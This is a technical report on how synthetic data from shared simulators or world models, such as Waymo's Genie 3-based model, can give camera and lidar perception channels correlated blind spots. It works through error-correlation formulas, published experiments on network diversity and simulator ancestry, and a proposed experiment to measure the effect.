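Ordinary training gave a better result. The group trained 90 network designs from 14 families on synthetic data alone. For each generator, designs with fewer errors on synthetic images also tended to have fewer on real ones. This relationship was strongest for the generator Qwen-Image, where synthetic error accounted for 92% of the variation in real error (r² = 0.92).

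This seems to conflict with the table above, in which Qwen-Image has the highest synthetic score and the lowest real one. But Odunlami and colleagues compared many networks trained on one generator's images, whereas Adamkiewicz and colleagues compared generators using the same network. A synthetic test may therefore help a team choose between networks, but it is a poor way to choose between data sources. The CARLA experiment with simulated lidar intensity also suggests the second point, since the data with the false cue gave the best simulator score among the corrected variants.

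A small experiment by Odunlami and colleagues suggests that a shared gap need not cause a shared failure, although they did not measure how often two networks failed on the same image. They moved synthetic points gradually away from the real ones and trained a simple network many times at each distance. At one distance, the best runs made only unavoidable errors, while the worst did no better than guessing. Outside the training data, a network's behavior depends partly on its design and starting weights, so two channels with the same gap may behave differently there. Developers can't count on this without real examples from the gap, because synthetic data can't show how either channel behaves in it.

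### Camera and lidar data from one model

When one model generates data for both sensors, a fault in what it depicts can reach both channels. The Waymo World Model, which Waymo announced in February 2026, is a prominent example of such a model. It builds on Genie 3, a general world model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo trained it further to also produce data for the company's own lidar sensors. This transfers what the model learned from 2D video into 3D point clouds, including for events that Waymo's cars have never recorded.

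Engineers can control a scene by prescribing how the Waymo car drives, by changing the road layout and the behavior of other road users, or by describing a change in words, such as snow or nightfall. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into the camera and lidar data that Waymo's sensors would have recorded. Waymo considers these scenes the most realistic because they start from actual footage. But a dashcam doesn't record lidar data, so the model has to infer every distance in the scan.

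Generating images and point clouds together helps keep them consistent. If separate models produced them, a pedestrian could appear in the images but not in the point cloud, or stand two meters to the left of where the images show her. A system that combines both sensors would then learn from contradictory data, and testing it on such scenes would show little about how it handles real ones.

The same consistency can hide an error. Suppose the model draws an elephant at half its real height and places lidar points on that small body. Both channels would then learn the same wrong size, and comparing the two sensors would not reveal the error. With separate generators, only one might have made the elephant too small, and the developers would have seen the mismatch. CARLA also derives its camera and lidar data from one scene, but an engineer can open the 3D model and measure it. With a world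 model, she needs a real elephant's dimensions and a way to measure the generated one.

Generated scenes of elephants on the road could introduce the same error into both channels. This risk is inferred from the design, and no published experiment described here has measured it. It applies to errors in shape, posture or movement, because a wrong texture would affect only the images. Hardly any real recordings of elephants on the road exist to correct such errors, but without the generated scenes both channels might miss the animal anyway.

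Outsiders can't judge how accurate Waymo's scenes are. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* points out that the company's announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluations.

It is also unclear whether Waymo uses the scenes for training, testing or both. In its announcement, Waymo describes simulation and a "more rigorous safety benchmark", which clearly includes testing. Waymo also says that the scenes prepare the driving system for rare situations, which could mean either, but does not state that the system's networks learn from the generated data. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reports that the technology uses these worlds "to train on edge-case scenarios", which suggests training, although journalists sometimes use "train" loosely to mean practice in a simulator.

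If Waymo uses the generated scenes only for testing, a badly drawn elephant does not affect what the channels learn, but it can still make a test misleading. Two channels that both detect the small generated elephant have passed the same flawed test, and both could still misinterpret a real one.

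## From a shared artifact to simultaneous failure

An artifact in shared synthetic data makes two channels miss the same pedestrian only if both networks learn it, later training does not correct it, and the vehicle encounters a real scene in which it affects detection. Even if such scenes are rare, they can remove most of the benefit of redundancy.

### Four conditions for a joint failure

Suppose every pedestrian in a simulator wears trousers, so a person always appears in the images and point clouds as a body on two separate legs. A camera network learns from the images, and a lidar network learns from the point clouds. Four conditions must hold for this artifact to make both networks miss a real person in a floor-length coat.

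The artifact has to be in both training sets. In this case it is, because it comes from the 3D models that both simulated sensors use. The solid windows in CARLA's lidar data would not meet this condition, since they don't affect the images.

A shared artifact can cause simultaneous failure only if both networks learn to rely on it. A network will use the gap between the legs if this helps it distinguish people from posts and trees. A network that uses the head and shoulders instead may still detect a person whose coat hides that gap. The lidar detector that learned a false pattern from simulated intensity in CARLA relied on such an artifact, though only in one channel. Two networks whose training data lack the same cases may also behave differently on those cases, as Odunlami and colleagues found in their small experiment.

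For the systems to fail together, this reliance has to remain after training on real data. Fine-tuning can correct it if the recordings contain enough people in long coats. If one pedestrian in 1,000 wears a long coat, the 4,487 pedestrians in KITTI's training data would include four or five. A test set of similar size would have about as few, so developers could easily overlook the problem.

Finally, the same real input has to expose the artifact in both channels. A person in a long coat ten meters away probably does. At 60 meters, the lidar may return too few points to show legs, so the lidar network will have learned to detect distant people without them, and only the camera network is at risk. Some real inputs are hard for two sensors even without a simulation artifact. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the example of stationary objects, which radar and lidar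 algorithms sometimes fail to separate from the background, so both may miss the same object.

Most artifacts will probably not meet all four of these conditions, but a simulator has many artifacts. If each of 50 shared artifacts independently had a 2% chance of meeting all four, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

### A shared blind spot in numbers

An artifact that meets all four conditions gives both channels the same blind spot, a set of real inputs on which they fail far more often than elsewhere. Suppose the blind spot covers 1% of inputs. Each channel fails with probability 0.5 inside it and 0.005 outside it. Write π for the share of inputs in the blind spot, a for the failure probability inside and b for the one outside. Each channel then fails with probability

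p = πa + (1 − π)b = 0.01 · 0.5 + 0.99 · 0.005 ≈ 1%,

and both fail with probability

πa² + (1 − π)b² = 0.01 · 0.25 + 0.99 · 0.000025 ≈ 0.25%.

Subtracting p² from the second result and dividing by p(1 − p) gives the error correlation:

ρ = π(1 − π)(a − b)² / (p(1 − p)) ≈ 0.25.

The correlation comes entirely from the difference between a and b. If the channels failed equally often on all inputs, ρ would be 0.

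If the channels instead have blind spots of the same size but on different inputs, each still fails on about 1% of inputs. When an input falls in one channel's blind spot, the other channel fails with probability 0.005, so both fail on 2 · 0.01 · 0.5 · 0.005 + 0.98 · 0.000025, or about 0.0075% of inputs. The table also includes blind spots that partly overlap.

| Share of each blind spot that the channels have in common | One channel fails | Both fail | ρ |
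|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1% | 0.25% | 0.25 |
| Half | 1% | 0.13% | 0.12 |
| A tenth | 1% | 0.032% | 0.02 |
| None | 1% | 0.0075% | just below 0 |

Joint failures are 34 times as frequent with a shared blind spot as with separate ones. With separate blind spots, they occur on slightly fewer inputs than the 0.0099% expected under complete independence, because each channel is most reliable in the other's blind spot. An overlap of a tenth makes joint failures more than four times as frequent as no overlap.

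These figures assume that failures are independent within each group of inputs. Among people in long coats, for instance, the lidar channel must be equally likely to miss someone whether or not the camera channel does. If both channels missed the same half of these people, joint failures would rise to 0.5% and ρ to 0.5. If the lidar channel found everyone in a long coat whom the camera channel missed, joint failures would drop to about 0.0025%. The joint failure rate can therefore vary 200-fold for the same blind spot size and the same failure rate within it. The upper part of that range seems more plausible for a shared artifact, because some coats hide the legs more completely than others, and people wearing them would be harder for both networks to detect.

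*Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* (2026) uses the same structure to study perception errors that share a hidden cause. A random event with probability π makes several errors likely at once. The paper tries a range of values for π and does not claim that any of them describes a real perception system. Similarly, an engineer who applies the blind-spot formula to a car needs π, a and b to calculate ρ, but she seldom knows any of them.

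### When fewer failures per channel mean more joint failures

The joint-failure formula also shows how far ρ can rise before it cancels the gain from a lower p. Suppose each channel fails on 1% of inputs, with ρ = 0.1. The share of inputs on which both fail is

0.01² + 0.1 · 0.01 · 0.99 = 0.109%.

Synthetic data then halves p to 0.005 but raises ρ to 0.3, and the result is

0.005² + 0.3 · 0.005 · 0.995 = 0.152%.

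Joint failures become 39% more frequent. They decrease only if ρ stays below

(0.00109 − 0.000025) / 0.004975 ≈ 0.21.

In the earlier spray example, wider randomization ranges raised ρ but made joint misses rarer, so a rise in ρ is not always a bad sign. The next table compares such a case with one in which the shared blind spot grows. Each channel again fails half the time inside the blind spot.

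| | Size of the blind spot | One channel fails | ρ | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before synthetic training | 0.41% | 1% | 0.10 | 0.109% |
| Fewer failures elsewhere, same blind spot | 0.41% | 0.5% | 0.20 | 0.103% |
| Fewer failures elsewhere, larger blind spot | 0.605% | 0.5% | 0.30 | 0.152% |

In the second row, ρ doubles even though the simulator has added no shared error and joint failures decrease slightly. Joint failures increase in the third row because the shared blind spot has grown by nearly half. A developer who measures only ρ before and after training could therefore reject useful data, so she needs to measure how often both channels fail.

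*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable language models make more similar mistakes, even after correcting for the agreement that high accuracy produces. This trend resembles a rising ρ. Similarity was only slightly greater on harder questions, so the trend is not mostly due to better models having only the hardest questions left to get wrong.

### Experiments with shared and separate data

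In 2021, three groups compared how training data and other choices affect whether image classification networks make the same mistakes. None of the groups used a driving simulator.

Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks on EMNIST (handwritten letters) and CIFAR10 (tiny photographs in ten classes). Within a pair, they varied the training data, the architecture or the method for setting the initial weights. To vary the data, they split the training images into two halves. To vary the architecture, they added a third layer to one of the networks. They averaged each result over ten runs. The table gives their values for ρ and accuracy, and the joint failure rates that follow from the formula.

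| What differs within the pair | EMNIST: ρ | Accuracy | Both fail | CIFAR10: ρ | Accuracy | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing but chance | 0.71 | 91.2% | 6.5% | 0.73 | 72.3% | 22% |
| Architecture and initialization | 0.71 | 91.1% | 6.5% | 0.74 | 72.1% | 23% |
| Training data | 0.58 | 89.7% | 6.5% | 0.66 | 66.1% | 26% |
| All three | 0.58 | 89.6% | 6.5% | 0.65 | 66.3% | 26% |

Separate training data clearly lowered ρ, while architecture and initialization had little effect. But accuracy also fell, and joint failures stayed equally common on EMNIST and increased on CIFAR10. Here the trade-off between p and ρ ran in the opposite direction, with the networks becoming more independent but less accurate. The loss of accuracy is puzzling because Gottschalk and colleagues write that every network, including those in pairs trained on the same data, learned from only half the images.

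The two halves also came from the same collection, so any systematic fault in how people wrote, photographed or labeled the images would appear in both. The experiment therefore resembles training two channels on different scenes from one simulator, and doesn't show what would happen with two simulators.

Gottschalk and colleagues also tried to train for independence directly by penalizing a network for making the same mistake as its partner. This lowered the correlation, but strong penalties made the networks less accurate. In another experiment, each network saw a 3D digit from a different angle, to roughly imitate different sensors. This reduced the correlation more, though not enough to treat the networks as independent.

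### How much data it takes to prove a low correlation

A developer might accept that ρ is uncertain and measure it for her own channels. Gottschalk and colleagues calculated how much real test data it takes to show that ρ is about as small as p. If the true correlation is 0, an estimate from N independent test cases has a standard error of about 1/√N. To prove that ρ is no larger than p, the developer therefore needs

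z/√N ≤ p, or N ≥ z²/p²,

where z² is between 2.7 and 13.8 in their calculation, depending on how much confidence she wants.

For p = 0.01, this is at least 27,000 cases. For the failure probability of 2 × 10⁻⁵ in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, it is about 7 billion. Testing for independence takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly, because p² is also the joint failure rate of two independent channels. In Gottschalk and colleagues' most favorable scenario for proving that a car drives better than a human, a direct test takes 1.5 trillion frames. Two independent channels would reduce this to 52 million, but proving their independence brings the requirement back to over a trillion. Mobileye's argument that redundancy reduces the validation data needed therefore requires evidence of independence other than such a test.

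Checking whether synthetic training has made joint failures more frequent takes much less data. In the trade-off example, the developer only has to show that ρ is below 0.21. If ρ is still 0.1 and p is 0.005, roughly 17,000 independent test cases give her an 80% chance of showing this at the usual 5% significance level. This figure holds only if she already knows the earlier joint failure rate well.

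### The same photographs in different textures

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, compared 52 networks with each other and with people on unusual images such as sketches and silhouettes. They measured error consistency, also called Cohen's kappa. *LAION-C* (2025), a newer benchmark, uses the same definition:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

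Here p_o is the share of images on which two networks are both right or both wrong, and p_e is the share expected if their errors were independent. Correcting for p_e matters because two networks with 95% accuracy agree in this sense on at least 90% of images, even if they never fail on the same image. If both networks have the same error rate, κ equals ρ.

One research group separated the effect of the data from that of the architecture by comparing ResNet-50, a standard image network trained on ImageNet, with two other networks. The first was VGG-16, which has a different architecture but was trained on the same photographs. The second was another ResNet-50, trained on Stylized-ImageNet, in which the textures of the images imitate paintings.

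| Test images | Different architecture, same data | Same architecture, different data |
|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Stylized images | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Edges only | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Silhouettes | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Shape of one object, texture of another | 0.59 | 0.27 |

In every test, changing the data reduced the agreement more than changing the architecture did. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on similar data learn the same shortcuts, whatever their design. The same mechanism would lead two channels to rely on one simulator artifact.

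The exception is silhouettes, which have no texture, and on which the two ResNets agreed almost as much as the networks trained on identical images did. Stylized-ImageNet changes the textures of ImageNet's photographs but largely keeps the shapes. Two channels could show similar agreement if developers give each its own rendering style but use the same 3D models for both. The evidence for this is thin, because the silhouette and edge tests had only 160 images each.

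Some of the low values may also make the errors look more independent than they are. If one network is wrong on 20% of images and the other on 60%, κ cannot exceed 0.29, even if the second network is wrong on every image the first gets wrong. A network trained on stylized images is probably much better at recognizing them, so the value of 0.09 may largely reflect a difference in accuracy.

Geirhos and colleagues also compared ResNet-50 with BagNet-9, which can use only small patches of an image, and with a vision transformer, a flexible network of a very different design. On sketches, κ was 0.31 with BagNet-9 and 0.67 with the vision transformer. A network that cannot use a shortcut is less likely to share the errors that the shortcut causes, just as a lidar channel avoids many errors in texture. But on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, the two values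 were almost equal (0.44 and 0.48), and the group acknowledges that its explanation may be wrong.

### Different training methods and larger datasets

Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, measured the opposite of agreement. Their error inconsistency D is the share of test images that exactly one of two networks classifies correctly. For two networks with the same error rate p, it is related to ρ by

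D = 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ).

With 76% accuracy, D would be about 36% if the errors were independent and 0 if they were identical.

The group studied 82 networks and compared each with a standard ResNet-50. Most comparisons used only networks with an accuracy between 74% and 78%, so that differences in quality could not explain the results. Error inconsistency was lowest when only the random starting weights differed, and increased in order with different training settings, architectures, training objectives and datasets.

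The largest differences can't be attributed to the data alone, because many of the networks trained on other datasets also had a different objective, such as matching images with captions instead of assigning them to classes. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues note that the most dissimilar pairs tended to differ in both dataset and objective. Still, the networks' specialties suggest that the data mattered. One network trained on captioned web images was better with human-made objects, while the standard network was better with nature. Combining two very different networks that were 76.5% and 75.5% accurate raised accuracy to 83.4%, so in this case diversity did not require less accurate networks.

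Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) qualify the finding that architecture hardly matters. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, they trained several kinds of model on the same 2,000 images from CIFAR-10. The errors of two convolutional networks correlated strongly with each other but only weakly with those of other kinds of model, such as random forests, which combine many decision trees. Gottschalk and colleagues added only one layer, a much smaller change than replacing the whole method. But Li and colleagues did not try to make their models accurate, and they tested each on only 500 images. Few developers would use a random forest to find pedestrians in raw images, so this kind of diversity may not be available at an acceptable accuracy.

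### Measurements from 2026

In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only and a lidar-only detector on nuScenes, a collection of real driving scenes, and recorded which of 187,544 labeled objects each one found. The table shows the misses and the correlations calculated from them.

| Objects | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | ρ |
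|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 0.40 |
| Pedestrians | 57.9% | 50.8% | 37.1% | 0.31 |
| Within 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 0.36 |
| Beyond 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 0.51 |

The rates are high partly because an object counts as missed unless the predicted box overlaps the true one enough when seen from above, which is hard to achieve with a camera that has to estimate distance. Even within 10 meters, both detectors missed the same object almost twice as often as independent detectors would have.

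Far objects are hard for both sensors, so the two can fail together even without a simulator artifact. The correlation for all objects together is higher than in three of the four distance bands. A developer who measures ρ = 0.3 for a pair trained on synthetic data therefore can't attribute all of that correlation to the simulator.

Paxton, Akagić and colleagues (2026), in *Data Safety*, varied the synthetic source. They fine-tuned three networks of different designs on 60,000 images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested them on real photographs from CIFAR-10. All three tended to mistake frogs for birds and cats. The confusion was much weaker when the same designs were trained on images from another generator. Stable Diffusion's frogs also differed more from real frogs than its images of other classes differed from real images of those classes, as measured by networks that compare image content.

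This comes close to showing a shared artifact that leads to shared failures, but it lacks a photograph-by-photograph comparison. If two networks each misclassify 40% of frogs, they could both be wrong on anywhere from none to 40% of the frogs, with 16% expected if their errors are independent. The second generator's images were also closer to real ones overall, so the experiment compares a worse source with a better one rather than a shared source with separate ones.

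*Modality Fault Lines* (2026) tested how the input affects shared failures in 14 models that combine several kinds of input, such as images and text. It measured the overlap between two models as the number of examples both fail divided by the number at least one fails. The average overlap rose from 0.17 on clean inputs to 0.49 with the strongest corruption of all inputs. The number of examples that at least ten models failed rose from 17 to 122.

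Models that seem diverse on clean inputs can fail together on difficult ones. But the overlap in their failures also rises when models fail more often. For two models that fail independently, each on a fraction p of examples, the overlap is p/(2 − p), which is 0.05 when p is 10% and 0.33 when p is 50%. Some of the reported increase would probably have occurred without any shared weakness.

### The missing experiment

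None of these experiments varied the simulator while holding everything else fixed. A basic experiment of this kind would need two simulators with the same sensor positions, number of scenes and mix of road users. A research group would train one camera network and one lidar network on each simulator, keeping the network designs, number of training steps and real fine-tuning data the same. The camera and lidar networks should learn from different scenes even when they use the same simulator. Otherwise, the effect of sharing scenes would look like the effect of sharing a simulator.

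The group would then run all four networks on the same real recordings, note which objects each one missed, and calculate ρ for every camera and lidar pair.

| | Lidar network from A | Lidar network from B |
|---|---|---|
| Camera network from A | shared source, ρ_AA | separate sources, ρ_AB |
| Camera network from B | separate sources, ρ_BA | shared source, ρ_BB |

The effect of sharing a simulator is the difference between the averages:

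(ρ_AA + ρ_BB)/2 − (ρ_AB + ρ_BA)/2.

Each network appears once in each average, so one unusually weak network would affect both averages. The group should also report how often both networks in each pair fail, since ρ alone can be misleading. It would need to repeat the training with several random seeds to see how much of the difference is due to chance. Varying the amount of real data would show when fine-tuning removes the shared errors. A pair trained only on real data would show how much correlation remains without any simulator.

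Two simulators differ in thousands of ways, so this experiment would not identify which artifact caused a joint failure. In a second version, the group could introduce known artifacts by making two copies of one simulator and removing the models of people in long coats from one and the models of people with umbrellas from the other. It would train both channels of one pair on the copy without long coats, and train a second pair with one channel on each copy. If both channels missed the same real people in long coats more often in the first pair than in the second, the missing models would be the likely cause, because everything else was the same. This version would test the four conditions directly but would not show how many such artifacts ordinary simulators have.

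Existing datasets may already be large enough for this test. If each detector misses about half of all pedestrians, as those of Cao and colleagues did, an experiment needs roughly 5,600 independent pedestrians per condition for an 80% chance of distinguishing ρ = 0.3 from ρ = 0.4. NuScenes has many more labeled objects than that, but the same person often appears in several frames, so it has fewer independent cases than labels. For channels as reliable as those in the trade-off example, distinguishing joint failure rates of 0.109% and 0.152% would take about 112,000 independent cases per condition. An experiment with today's public detectors could therefore show whether a shared simulator raises ρ, but the effect might differ in size for channels that fail on only one input in a hundred.

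## Separate simulators, shared ancestry and real data

A developer who suspects that one simulator has given both channels the same blind spot can use a different simulator for each channel, train both channels on several simulators, or give synthetic data to only one channel. These remedies differ in how they affect each channel's failure rate and how much the channels' failures overlap, and each works less well if the data sources have a common origin.

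### Three ways to allocate the sources

Suppose simulators A and B create non-overlapping blind spots like those in the earlier calculation. Each blind spot covers 1% of real inputs, and a channel fails on 50% of inputs inside its blind spot and 0.5% outside it. Two channels trained on A then fail together on 0.25% of inputs, while a camera channel trained on A and a lidar channel trained on B fail together on only 0.0075%.

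Training both channels on A and B is harder to assess. Each channel now learns from both simulators' errors, but one simulator may supply what the other lacks. If only A lacks people in long coats, B's scenes can teach both channels to recognize them. Write x for the failure rate that remains inside the two blind spots after mixed training, a and b for the original rates inside and outside, and π for the size of each blind spot. The blind spots then contribute 2πx² to the joint failure rate, compared with 2πab for separate simulators. If nothing changes elsewhere, mixing gives fewer joint failures only if

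x < √(ab) = √(0.5 · 0.005) = 5%.

The mixture therefore has to remove nine tenths of the failures in each blind spot, which is demanding. In the M4World experiment, 500 generated clips of tree-hauling trucks reduced a detector's miss rate from 99% to about 30%, a reduction of about seven tenths.

The table adds a lidar channel that trains only on real data and fails on 2% of inputs, independently of A's errors.

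| Training sources | Camera fails | Lidar fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for both | 1% | 1% | 0.25% |
| A for the camera, B for the lidar | 1% | 1% | 0.0075% |
| A and B for both, x = 20% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.08% |
| A and B for both, x = 2% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.003% |
| A for the camera, real data only for the lidar | 1% | 2% | 0.02% |

With x = 20%, mixed training makes each channel slightly better than separate simulators would, but joint failures are eleven times as frequent.

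The lidar channel's failures would probably be concentrated in the coverage gap that led the developer to use synthetic data, not spread evenly as the last row assumes. Suppose that in this gap the lidar channel misses 90% of pedestrians and the camera channel, after synthetic training, misses 20%. If these misses are independent, both channels miss the same pedestrian 18% of the time. If both had trained on the same synthetic scenes and each missed 20%, they would miss the same pedestrian at most 20% of the time, and only 4% if their misses were independent.

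Keeping synthetic data away from one channel gains very little in situations that real data rarely covers, because that channel handles them very poorly. It helps more in ordinary situations, where real data is plentiful and a simulator artifact would affect only the other channel. A developer could give both channels simulated scenes of the rarely covered situations, and give simulated ordinary traffic to only one.

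### Training on several simulators

In the closest training experiment, *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) trained networks to find runways in images from a landing aircraft. The images came from three virtual globes (Google Earth, Bing Maps and ArcGIS) and two flight simulators (X-Plane and Flight Simulator). A common file specified the aircraft's positions, so each source could show the same approaches. After quality control, the dataset contained about 110,000 images. They used half of the airports for training and half for testing.

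The group trained eleven detectors of one design: five on one source each, five on all sources but one, and one on all five. The detector trained on everything had the best average score on the test images. Among the single-source detectors, the one trained on Google Earth scored highest and the one trained on X-Plane lowest. The X-Plane detector did well on X-Plane images and poorly on all others.

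The detector trained on all five sources had an advantage because its training data included every kind of test image. It probably also had several times as many training images as the single-source detectors. The detectors trained on four sources are a fairer test of variety, because the fifth source was new to them. They scored closer to the five-source detector than to the single-source detectors, though having more training images could explain part of this. Variety within one simulator, as in domain randomization, can help too. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* cites a detector of military vehicles that Heslinga and others improved by varying its simulated images more.

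Detectors trained on images from either ArcGIS or Bing Maps worked reasonably well on images from the other, but less well on images from Google Earth and Flight Simulator. ArcGIS and Bing Maps both lay flat satellite photographs over the terrain. A developer who trained one channel on each would have separate suppliers, but the channels might learn much the same errors. X-Plane and ArcGIS differ more, but a channel trained only on X-Plane might be too weak to be useful alongside another.

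That last concern depends on how well such a channel handles real images, which Bougacha and colleagues did not test. In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) tested a detector on 200 real daytime images from airports absent from the training data. It reached an average precision of 59.04 after training on 10,000 images from X-Plane 12, while the same design reached 58.60 after training on 1,000 real images. Chigot and colleagues suggest that earlier training on ordinary photographs helped the X-Plane detector. A network that transfers badly to other simulators can therefore still work on real images, so scores on other simulators are a poor substitute for testing on real images.

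Training a second channel on data from a different source can make that channel much less accurate. Jadon and colleagues trained detectors on four synthetic road datasets and tested them on Cityscapes, a collection of real street scenes. Mean average precision ranged from 9.9 for VIPER to 48.6 for RealDriveSim, and Synscapes came close to the top with 44.1. A developer who trained one channel on VIPER for diversity would probably lose more from that channel's low accuracy than she gained from a lower error correlation.

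Synscapes and RealDriveSim would make a better pair. Detectors trained on Synscapes scored higher for people (61.6 against 56.4), while those trained on RealDriveSim scored higher for riders (67.4 against 59.3) and bicycles (49.0 against 33.3). This suggests that they make partly different mistakes. A developer needs to know how often two detectors miss the same object, but neither the runway nor the road experiment counted this.

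### Two simulators as a test of one network

Research on testing has gone further in comparing simulators. In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) asked whether two general-purpose simulators, which they called "digital siblings", can together predict when a self-driving car will leave its lane. They used BeamNG and Udacity as the siblings, and the car was a digital twin of the Donkey Car, a one-sixteenth-scale electric car.

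A search program generated winding roads in each sibling and looked for those on which the car came close to leaving its lane. Every road then also ran in the other sibling. The group sorted the roads by number of turns and sharpest curve, and calculated the share of failures for each type of road in each sibling. It multiplied the two shares:

f = f(BeamNG) · f(Udacity).

A type of road therefore counts as dangerous only if the car fails on it in both siblings. For example, on roads with three turns and a curvature of 0.25, one network failed in Udacity but not in BeamNG, so the product was zero. The network did not fail on these roads in the twin either.

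The group tested two versions of each of three lane-keeping networks (DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch). One used simulator images, and the other used images a generative network had altered to resemble photographs of a real test track. The table shows how strongly the predictions correlated with failures in the twin.

| Network | Images | BeamNG | Udacity | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | simulated | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
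| Chauffeur | simulated | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Epoch | simulated | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| DAVE-2 | altered | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Chauffeur | altered | 0.417 | 0.34 | 0.422 |
| Epoch | altered | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.45 |

The combination was better than either sibling in four of six cases, but in two of those the gain was 0.01 or less. It mainly protects against unknowingly choosing the worse simulator. However, it discards every failure that appears in only one sibling, even if a real car would fail there too.

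Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, ran two simulators during the search for failures instead of combining their results afterward. Their program MultiSim favors roads on which the car strays far from the center of its lane in both simulators and by a similar distance. A road counts as a failure if the car strays more than 2.2 meters. They then ran some of the failures five times in a third simulator and called a failure valid if it recurred every time.

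On average, 70% of the failures MultiSim found were valid, compared with 65% and 47% for the two other methods. The paper's introduction gives 65% for the digital siblings and 47% for a search in one simulator, but its summary of the results lists them in the opposite order.

If the introduction is right, the comparison with a single simulator favors MultiSim, because a failure found in one simulator had to recur in both of the others, while a failure found by MultiSim had already occurred in two and had to recur only in the third. If each additional simulator confirmed 70% of failures, regardless of how the search found them, the single-simulator rate would be 0.7 · 0.7, or 49%. That is almost the reported figure, so the averages alone don't show that searching in two simulators finds better tests.

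The results also depended heavily on the network. For DAVE-2, 99% of the failures found in both BeamNG and the Donkey simulator also occurred in Udacity, compared with about 25% for TCP, a network that also receives the planned path. Sorokin and colleagues observed that cars steer less sharply in Udacity than in the other two simulators. A simulator in which the car fails easily will reproduce many failures, whether or not they would occur on a real road.

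Some disagreements had recognizable causes. In BeamNG, DAVE-2 sometimes moved into the left lane on a short stretch of road before a left turn, but in Donkey it stayed in its lane. A classifier given only the shape of a road could predict fairly well whether the two simulators would give different results. When it compared a road where the results differed with one where they matched, it rated the first as more likely to produce a disagreement 81% to 89% of the time. Many of the disputed roads were neither clearly easy nor clearly hard, so a small difference can change the result, but the disagreements were too regular to be mere noise.

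This supports the reasoning behind using a different simulator for each channel, because at least some of a simulator's errors are specific to it. It does not show that doing so works, because every network in both studies was trained on all three simulators, and so neither study compared networks with different training sources. Both studies also used a simulator for the final evaluation, so an error common to all three would have been counted as correct.

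### Different names, common ancestors

Two sources with different names can share a game engine, purchased 3D models, a map format, a labeling program or a base model. If two companies buy the same 20 virtual pedestrians, their simulators will lack the same body shapes. If a map format can't describe potholes, every simulator that builds its roads from that format alone will have roads without potholes.

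A common ancestor is a reason to look for shared errors, but it doesn't prove that they exist. In five of the six cases in the table above, BeamNG predicted failures in the Donkey twin better than Udacity did, even though Udacity has more in common with the Donkey simulator. Those two both run on the Unity game engine and treat cars as rigid bodies, whereas BeamNG models cars that can bend. For lane keeping at low speed, how sharply the car steers may matter more than which engine renders the road.

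The sources discussed here have several ancestors in common.

| Ancestor | Sources that share it | What they could inherit |
|---|---|---|
| Unity engine | Udacity and Donkey simulators | Errors in light or in the physics of rigid bodies |
| Scenario rules | All five runway sources | No bad weather, and no runways without standard threshold markings |
| Labeling procedure | All five runway sources | Runway corners shifted in the same direction |
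| Real photographs | The altered images from BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey | The look of one test track |
| Video encoder | Wan2.2 and Cosmos 3 | The same loss of fine detail |

The runway data shows that image sources can share an ancestor through software that corrects labels, even if it generates no images. Bougacha and colleagues corrected the runway coordinates separately for each source but used the same procedure each time. A detector trained on 500 hand-labeled images finds the markings at the end of the runway, and a program calculates the corners from them. If the detector drew its boxes slightly too narrow, the runway labels in all five sources would also be too narrow, and training each channel on a different source would not prevent the shared error.

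Products with different names can also share a platform. *Sim-to-Real Fruit Detection Using Synthetic Data* notes that Isaac Sim, NVIDIA's robot simulator, is built on the company's Omniverse platform. If a team used Isaac Sim for one channel and another Omniverse product for the other, both channels could learn the same rendering errors.

Generative models make ancestry harder to trace, because they learn from other sources' output. NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes a family of world models that the company offers for producing training data. The synthetic data used to train its video generator includes a collection of driving scenes called SDG-DriveSim. Suppose that a team trains its camera channel on Cosmos 3 videos, and its lidar channel on scans from the software that produced SDG-DriveSim. The two chains would be:

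software → SDG-DriveSim → Cosmos 3 → generated video → camera channel

software → simulated lidar scans → lidar channel

Two channels can inherit the same error even if they seem diverse because one learns from a generative model and the other from a simulator. If every truck in the shared simulation software is two meters too short, that error can reach both channels. It may well disappear in the longer chain, because Cosmos 3 also learned from other video that could correct it. No experiment described here has followed an error through such a chain.

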